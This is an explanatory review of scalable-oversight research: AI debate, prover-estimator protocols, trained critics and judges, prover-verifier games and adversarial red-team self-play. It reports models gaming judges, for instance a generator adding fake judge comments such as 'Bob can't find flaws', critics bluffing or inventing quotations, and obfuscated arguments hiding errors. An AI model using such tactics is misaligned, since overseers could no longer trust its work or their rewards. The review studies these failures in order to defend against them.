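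Two conditions held in the three pairs that gained and failed in the two that didn't. The critic has to be better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the answer itself in a sample of its correct verdicts. With gpt-oss, the judge largely stopped doing so once it had a critic.

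All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but the critics for two of them didn't help, so this advantage was not enough. On the code problems, adding a second model that argued for its own answer also gave no reliable gain, and it made the weakest judge worse.

When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score without a critic rose from 69.2 to 80.5, but its score with a critic stayed at about 83.5. The weaker judge with a critic did at least as well as the stronger judge without one, and the critic's accuracy seems to have limited how high either judge could score with its help. The gain in this pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

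We can't tell which condition matters more, because there are only five pairs and both conditions fail together. The critics were also not trained to win, so their training gave them no particular incentive to mislead the judge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic as capable as the policy can still be unable to find a fault that it knows is there. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this as the obfuscated arguments problem, which emerged when people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater would build a long argument containing an error, and neither debater knew where the error was.

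Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number whose factors nobody knew. A standard test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who says it has none can pick a number X and make two claims, that it has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle this case, because a judge can see that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues from that subclaim and repeats the process.

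If each claim splits into ten subclaims, four rounds of splitting produce 10,000 small claims. If only one of them is false, a critic who chooses at random has one chance in 10,000 of reaching it. Since no critic can do better than choosing at random, this is already the best response, and more training won't help.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

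### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The policy is now a prover and the overseer an estimator. The prover answers a question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
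2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator forecasts which of them are true.
3. The prover gains if the new forecast implies that the old probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's forecast.

Suppose the main claim holds only if all ten of the prover's subclaims are true, but one is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator forecasts that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each subclaim a probability of 90% and the main claim a probability of 0. If the prover picks a subclaim and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps it.

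The same forecast would also hurt an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator is wrong about the main claim by 1 but wrong about each subclaim by only 0.1, and the error may shrink again in the next round. The protocol therefore needs the stability assumption, which limits how fast errors can shrink. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The protocol then multiplies rewards by ρ each round to make up for the shrinking error.

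If a claim is true when most studies support it, and two thirds do, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. This is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one error is enough, so ρ = 50. When n subclaims must all be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ = n.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over d levels, against an estimator of any size. Second, for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the prover's rate of correct answers, plus a small error η. The second part doesn't require a stable argument, so an unstable argument may cause the protocol to reject a true answer but does not make it reward false ones.

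The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but it doesn't have to be more capable, because it can be a circuit that queries the prover's own model. The circuit's size grows with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so going from two subclaims to four makes it 128 times as large. Its size also grows with 1/η², and η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels.

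This is the best theoretical case for making up for an overseer's lack of capability, and it requires training that keeps the overseer close to its best response. The guarantee of correct answers holds when the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds, as in the sequential game of Jin and colleagues. But the theorem proves only that a good estimator exists. The procedure in the proof can't be run because it needs the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good estimator, as one experiment with language models has tried to do. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, not for each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of the stability assumption after finding that an earlier one made the main theorem wrong.

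*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The overseer first calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the policy's argument to errors in its subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the policy loses at once. Otherwise the overseer picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and repeats the process on that subclaim. If the answer is wrong, each pick leads to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels the overseer catches the error with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels this is 1/64, and about 290 runs of the protocol catch a wrong answer 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims per level, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements.

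Here the overseer never has to know which subclaim is false, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question. The overseer has little left to learn, so its learning rate hardly matters. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if its only access to human judgement is by asking questions, because any such method needs on the order of ρ^d questions. Delicate arguments therefore still require many questions, however well the overseer is trained. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

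### Advantages other than capability

Developers can give a weaker overseer more computation per decision, such as by having it judge the same output several times and taking a majority vote. Engels and colleagues did this with five votes in Backdoor Code. Voting reduces random errors. If five votes are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Votes from one model tend to share mistakes, though, which makes this gain smaller. Voting also can't reveal a fault that the model usually misses. If a well-hidden fault makes each independent vote right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

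Extra information can help an overseer more than extra computation. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive results for debate come from experiments in which the judge could not see reference material that the debaters had. Debate may have helped there mainly by passing on the missing information. Developers who have such material can give it to the overseer directly, along with any answer keys, test results and records of planted faults. These labels may let a small monitor recognise a fault that a larger monitor without them would have to work out, but only for the kinds of fault the labels cover.

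Giving the overseer access to the policy's reasoning addresses Christiano's worry that the policy has information about how it produced an output that the overseer lacks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that reading a model's written reasoning often makes monitoring much more accurate, but that the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, including reward hacks. Training against a monitor can make these omissions worse. The paper's training method restored much of the missing information without feedback from a monitor, so the policy had no particular monitor to learn to evade.

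An overseer can also question the policy more than once. Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so it can't adjust its answer to suit. Unlike a person under cross-examination, a restored model also has no memory of earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses this advantage in a protocol that restores the policy's saved state before every query. Its experiment is only a proof of concept, because the checker could have estimated the answers to the simple image problems alone with about as many observations. The paper also doesn't count the resources needed to save and restore the model.

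The overseer can be a copy of the policy's own model, as the critic was in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. This closes most of the gap in general ability, and works when a model can recognise mistakes it would make itself. But a copy probably shares the policy's blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language-model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A less capable model from a different developer may therefore catch some mistakes a copy would miss, and developers could use both.

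## Does a trained critic keep a language model honest before a weaker judge?

Elasky and colleagues prompted their critics to check answers but did not train them. In the three pairs of models that gained from debate, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Training a critic to win could make the judge reject more right answers. If the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, it earns the same reward for getting a right answer rejected as for exposing a wrong one.

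### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic of this kind at Google DeepMind and reported the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model's verdicts on a policy's answers serve as the reward. In their experiment, a generator attempted competition mathematics problems, the critic argued that each solution was wrong, and a judge decided whether the final answer was correct.

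The generator and the critic were a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with two different prompts, so every update changed both. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation of a model to train the next one.

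The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, so a vote of six to two for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The generator and the critic both reasoned privately before writing the text that the judge saw. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

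| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain is small, and the paper's estimate of a 99.87% probability that debate was better is overconfident because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the figure for training on the true answers comes from a single run.

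Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

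### How the generator fooled the judge

Without a critic, the generator learned to add comments to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The problem asks for the number of possible typing orders after lunch. The generator's solution allowed any of letters 1 to 7 to remain but assumed that letter 9 would be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain,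 there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704. The judge accepted the generator's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the critic's name in the prompts.

Such tricks spread easily because they don't depend on the problem. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the policy trained on true answers did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the policy trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers infer that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. If so, a few prompts where the judge is easy to fool could teach the policy a habit it applies everywhere.

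With a critic, the generator did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Its standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which the critic often did early in training. By the end it rarely conceded anything, and a more combative prompt led to the same behaviour.

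In another experiment, the prompt told the generator to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training on the reward still raised it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. This is a mild test, since a model can probably drop an instruction in a prompt more easily than a tendency from earlier training. Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right, so the experiment can't show whether the generator reported its reasoning honestly.

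Two simpler ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than before. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Balancing the two players

In the first debate runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew long, and because the judge tended to believe longer arguments, the critic soon won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, much as GAN training stalls when the discriminator overpowers the generator.

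Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy did not drop. They think debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the players are restricted in some way. However, some errors in a long proof are hard to explain in 100 words.

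In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive whatever critique follows. They consider this partly desirable because developers would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the critic. They therefore want the critic to attack as hard as a lawyer would, even if it sometimes lies. Lies become a problem when they change the verdict often enough to make the reward unreliable.

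Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable. The generator and critic share weights, so this slowed both equally and left no timescale ratio τ to adjust. Only about half of the training samples taught the model to write solutions, which slowed the generator further.

The lower rate complicates the comparison with the baseline, because a generator that changes more slowly should take longer to learn to fool the judge, even without a critic. The critic probably did help, since slower learning alone would not obviously produce a higher peak. But a baseline at the same low rate would show how much of the judge's stability came from the critic.

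An extra round of debate, in which the generator replies to the critic, helped when the judge was weakened but not when it was normal. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Adding a critic then helped the verdicts and the generator stay accurate, and adding the generator's rebuttal helped both further. With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced a generator almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critic alone.

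In debates before the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator replied with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when the debate included a rebuttal, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to check.

### Whether the critic has to learn

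In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen outside models as critics. The generator did no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator.

Arcadia Alignment, which researches debate, found little benefit from optimising the critic. Its 2026 study used sampling instead of training, which would have taken more compute. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model judged the resulting debates. They then imitated a better-trained player by choosing the best of several samples. For example, a stronger critic uses whichever of ten critiques most lowers the judge's opinion of the solution. In a pool of 50, this raises the chance of using the most damaging critique from 2% to about 18%.

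On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no further measurable difference on coding problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals raised accuracy on code and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

These findings may be compatible. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run. A generator that trains against a frozen critic for thousands of steps can learn what that critic overlooks, and only a critic that keeps learning can respond. Arcadia's researchers also suggest that training the critic may start to help once the generator exploits the fixed one. Their main experiment had only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. On current evidence, a frozen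 critic looks adequate for selecting among a model's existing answers, but a poor choice for long training.

### A critic that exploited the judge

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a less reassuring result. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as both generator and critic on problems from a well-known collection of competition mathematics, with a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training on the judge alone and by training on true answers, but the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 steps.

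Most of the new errors were rejections of correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In a four-turn version, where the critic had two turns, it often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

The generator's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse. Suppose three quarters of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdict is then right 82.5% of the time. If the critic learns to bluff and the acceptance rates fall to 30% and 5%, the verdict is right only about 46% of the time, below the 75% the judge would get by accepting everything. But a correct solution is six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still pushes the generator towards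 correct solutions. The MCC falls from 0.52 to 0.25, and it reaches zero only when the two acceptance rates are equal.

The generator can therefore tolerate a good deal of exploitation by the critic, but not an unlimited amount, since the difference between the acceptance rates shrinks as both approach zero. The Qwen runs lasted about 100 steps and the published comparison used one random seed, so they don't show how long the accuracy gains would have continued.

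Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly, so the other team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. This explanation of the difference is plausible because if 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that exposes every real error and makes no false claims wins only 5% of rounds, and it can win more only by misleading the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong at first, so an honest critic had many more errors to find.

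But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic exploited the judge on hard problems when it had no word limit. It also invented quotations when the judge was weaker, even under a word limit. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words, compared with at most 150 in DeepMind's main runs, and its usual judge was a much smaller model. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the critic learned the same tactics, but more slowly and with less effect.

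The strength of the judge and the length of the critiques therefore seem to matter at least as much as the difficulty of the problems. The other team blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. Those features make exploitation possible, but DeepMind's two-turn debates have them too, so they don't by themselves explain why the results differed. A direct test would be to rerun the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit, or DeepMind's on easier problems.

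### Training the judge as well

The alternative to restraining the critic is to train the judge. Early work on debate training was mostly about whether training the debaters would help a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that it did on reading comprehension questions, after earlier attempts had shown no significant gain. The debaters argued for assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether training made a model's own answers more accurate.

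Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the judge too. In their work at OpenAI, a large model called the prover wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller verifier scored how likely each was to be correct. The verifier both looked for errors and gave the verdict, so it was critic and judge in one. Training alternated between the two models in rounds:

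1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The verifier is frozen, and a new prover trains against it. Half the time its prompt asks for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and half the time for an incorrect one that does.
3. The round ends when the incorrect solutions convince the verifier as well as the correct ones do. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

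Both models restart each round from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changes. As in fictitious play, the verifier can't forget an old trick, because examples of it stay in the data. Kirchner and colleagues describe a game in which the verifier commits first and the prover then responds as well as it can. This order also suits deployment, because a monitor is in the verifier's position when developers freeze it before training a policy against it.

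The provers needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues confirmed this with separate attackers trained only to deceive. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled until the fourth round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack in these tests succeeded after the initial round, even with 8,000 training steps.

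A larger verifier was not always better, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and training became unstable. A gap in ability between overseer and policy is therefore not always harmful, as long as the overseer can check the work.

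Training for the small verifier also helped people check the cooperative prover's work. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged it more accurately in later rounds. However, this prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form easier to check.

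Kirchner and colleagues could retrain the verifier safely because they had the correct answers. Without labels, a new verifier could not learn that last round's most convincing solutions were wrong. DeepMind's debate training does not need labels, but its judge can't learn from its mistakes.

### An estimator that did not learn

Prover-estimator debate also trains the model that assesses the arguments, and its theory relies on the estimator being close to its best response. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it with language models, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. They started with Llama models of 1 billion parameters and later tried 3 and 8 billion.

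The questions were multiple-choice and about long passages. The prover split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator gave each a probability p. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, labeled each subclaim true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The estimator was trained to lower its Brier score, the average of (y − p)².

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models showed no clear improvement either. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5.

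Such vague probabilities may have been nearly the best the estimator could do. If 60% of subclaims are true and the estimator can't tell which, it does best by always answering 0.6, for an average Brier score of 0.24. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, which is barely worse. The estimator would be perfectly calibrated, and right 60% of the time if it had to say true or false, but its answers wouldn't single out the prover's errors.

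Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, because rules that make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium do not guarantee that gradient training can learn that strategy. The theory of minimax training gives good reasons to accept the general point, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover barely changed, so the estimator was doing ordinary supervised learning on labeled subclaims from an almost fixed source. That learning failed before the two models had any real chance to disrupt each other.

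Guan and Hou discuss three simpler explanations: small models, incoherent subclaims and unreliable labels. They also had little computing power. A prover that updates every fifth iteration gets only 20 updates in 100 iterations, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

In future work, they plan to first check the labels and train the estimator on its own until its probabilities improve. Both steps address what went wrong. They also suggest training the prover even more slowly once joint training resumes. That may help later, but it would not have helped here because the prover was already barely changing.

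### Whether the critic or the judge must stay ahead

When the judge is frozen, the critic is the only part of the oversight that learns, so in the minimax problem y is the critic's parameters. The judge is part of the payoff f, which is the share of votes against the generator. The critic's best response is therefore the most persuasive critique, which may not be the most accurate one. Bringing the critic closer to that best response helps only if the judge finds true criticisms more convincing than false ones.

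A stronger critic normally lowers both acceptance rates from the earlier calculation, the one for wrong solutions and the one for right solutions. The reward becomes more informative if the rate for wrong solutions falls by more, and less informative otherwise. Word limits probably work because a critic can often state a real error briefly, while a bluff gains more from length and repetition.

The critic therefore has to stay ahead of the generator by catching its new mistakes, and the judge has to stay ahead of the critic by recognising when its claims are empty. The judge can do this without being better at mathematics than the generator. Freezing the judge is risky because the critic keeps getting more persuasive while the judge gets no better at resisting it.

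Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge was the bigger limitation. They froze the generator and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. It could recognise many errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or rarely changed.

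The rules also made the judge's task harder than necessary. The judge had to rule on the generator's final answer, so even after the critic found a flawed step, the judge might have to solve the problem again to know whether the answer was wrong. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debates meant to make judging easier by having the debaters break a claim into smaller and smaller parts until the judge could decide one directly.

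Judges can respond differently to the same kind of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement about little-known scientific developments and another copy argue for a false one. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single adviser did not help them. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

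The human result is encouraging but modest, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment selected people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. The debaters also had no training in persuasion, so people might judge less accurately with a critic that had learned which arguments work on them.

Adding judges made the verdict more accurate when the judges were people. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting helped them most, raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy. DeepMind's eight votes all came from one model, so they shared its consistent mistakes, which are the kind that training leads a critic to exploit.

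Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this. They added the critic to do that. But the fixed judge also rewards the critic, so the same argument applies to the critic. A word limit slows the discovery of flaws. To correct them, developers would have to retrain the judge on the critic's latest arguments, and they would need an independent way to tell which of those were sound.

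## What happens when red-team models and reward models are retrained along with the policy?

In most of the debate experiments, the judge stayed frozen, partly because retraining it takes independent labels. Red-teaming avoids some of this difficulty because a separate classifier or judge model decides whether the defender's answers were acceptable. If developers trust those decisions, they can retrain the overseer, here the red-team model (the attacker), as often as they like. A reward model judges the answers itself, so retraining it helps only if developers have some other way to tell good answers from bad ones.

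### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to play both attacker and defender, using a method called Self-RedTeam that they first released in 2025. Half the time, the attacker starts from a harmful request and tries to make it look innocent. Otherwise, it starts from a harmless request and tries to make it look suspicious. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns the opposite. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

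Their theorem concerns a simplified game in which a harmful answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0. Suppose instead that the defender gave a harmful answer to one prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the average must already be −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game was not at an equilibrium.

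As Liu and colleagues point out, the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. It also defines safety by the reward model's score. If the reward model rates some kind of dangerous advice as safe, a defender at equilibrium may give that advice.

The proof assumes the defender's answer to each prompt is fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender answers a prompt harmfully with probability p and otherwise gives an answer that scores s. The average is −p + (1 − p)s, which is at least 0 whenever p is at most s/(1 + s). With s = 1, the theorem would allow harmful answers to that prompt half the time. A defender at equilibrium would not do this on prompts the attacker sends, because it would gain by stopping, but it has no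 such incentive on other prompts.

The proof also needs a refusal to score at least 0 on every prompt. In training, the defender gains h for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains k for deciding correctly whether to refuse, and loses k for deciding wrongly. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore scores h − k, while giving a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores k − h. The theorem works as intended only if h is larger than k. If they are equal, both responses score 0, and the harmful answer counts as safe under the theorem.

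The extra rewards used in training, such as one for preserving the intent of each request, create a further problem. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use and argue that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the limits they suggest rules that defender out by forbidding refusals of harmless prompts. We could repair the proof by assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt and still answers the harmless ones, but this assumes much of what the theorem was meant to show.

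### Training only one side

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training only the defender. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The WildJailbreak and HarmBench figures are attack success rates, the share of each benchmark's disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on ordinary instructions.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Ordinary instructions |
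|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversation examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversation examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced a safer defender in both comparisons. Adversarial training made the model much worse at following ordinary instructions until the researchers mixed examples of its own earlier answers to harmless prompts into the training data. With self-play, adding these examples reduced the safety gain.

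The comparison may overstate the value of an adaptive attacker. The defender-only runs appear to have used plain requests, while in self-play the attacker rewrote half of them. Some of the improvement may come simply from practising on disguised requests.

When only the attacker was trained, its success rate against the frozen defender stayed high, but 86.3% of its attacks came to rely on a single tactic, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the intent of the original request. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A frozen defender never learns to resist a successful attack, so training gives the attacker no incentive to find another. This is the same mode collapse seen in GAN generators, and here training the defender too reduced it.

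### AdvGame and its ablations

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of whether the attacker needs to learn. Their method, Meta's AdvGame, updates the attacker and defender in the same step but keeps their weights separate. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Sharing weights could also make the attacker refuse to attack.

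AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum payoff, which would reward the attacker whenever the defender does badly. The attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This is too easy for the attacker, and the defender learns little about safety from it. Instead, the attacker's reward depends on how fully the defender complies with a harmful request or how thoroughly it avoids answering a harmless one, so gibberish earns the attacker little in either case.

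This objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's own rewards, which depend on yes-or-no labels for harm and refusal. If the defender answers a harmless request with gibberish, the answer is neither harmful nor a refusal, so the defender gets the full reward. If it answers a harmful request with gibberish, the attacker gets only the part of its reward given when the defender doesn't refuse.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each model has a separate parameter for every possible answer and the defender is given the request each prompt came from. Under these assumptions, the defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. A real defender has to generalise from its training prompts, so the attacker matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

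For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each one twice. A larger judge model compares the answers in pairs, which Paulus and colleagues expected to be more reliable and harder to exploit than scoring answers individually. Versions of the attacker and defender with running averages of their parameters generate all the prompts and answers used in training, and these averaged models are also the final product. Averaging therefore affects training itself, whereas developers usually average only the model they deploy.

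The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, scores for single answers | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
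| AdvGame, no averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame, trained with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The fixed attacker learned to write prompts in the required format but not to make them more effective. Training the attacker for effectiveness too made almost no difference on HarmBench but halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. A learning attacker therefore seems to help mainly with attacks that the fixed one doesn't cover, which fits the idea that the attacker's role is to choose which attacks the policy trains on.

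Pairwise judging and averaging mattered more than training the attacker. When the judge scored single answers, rewards on validation prompts were higher, but the defender was less safe. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards, which Paulus and colleagues take as a possible sign of reward hacking.

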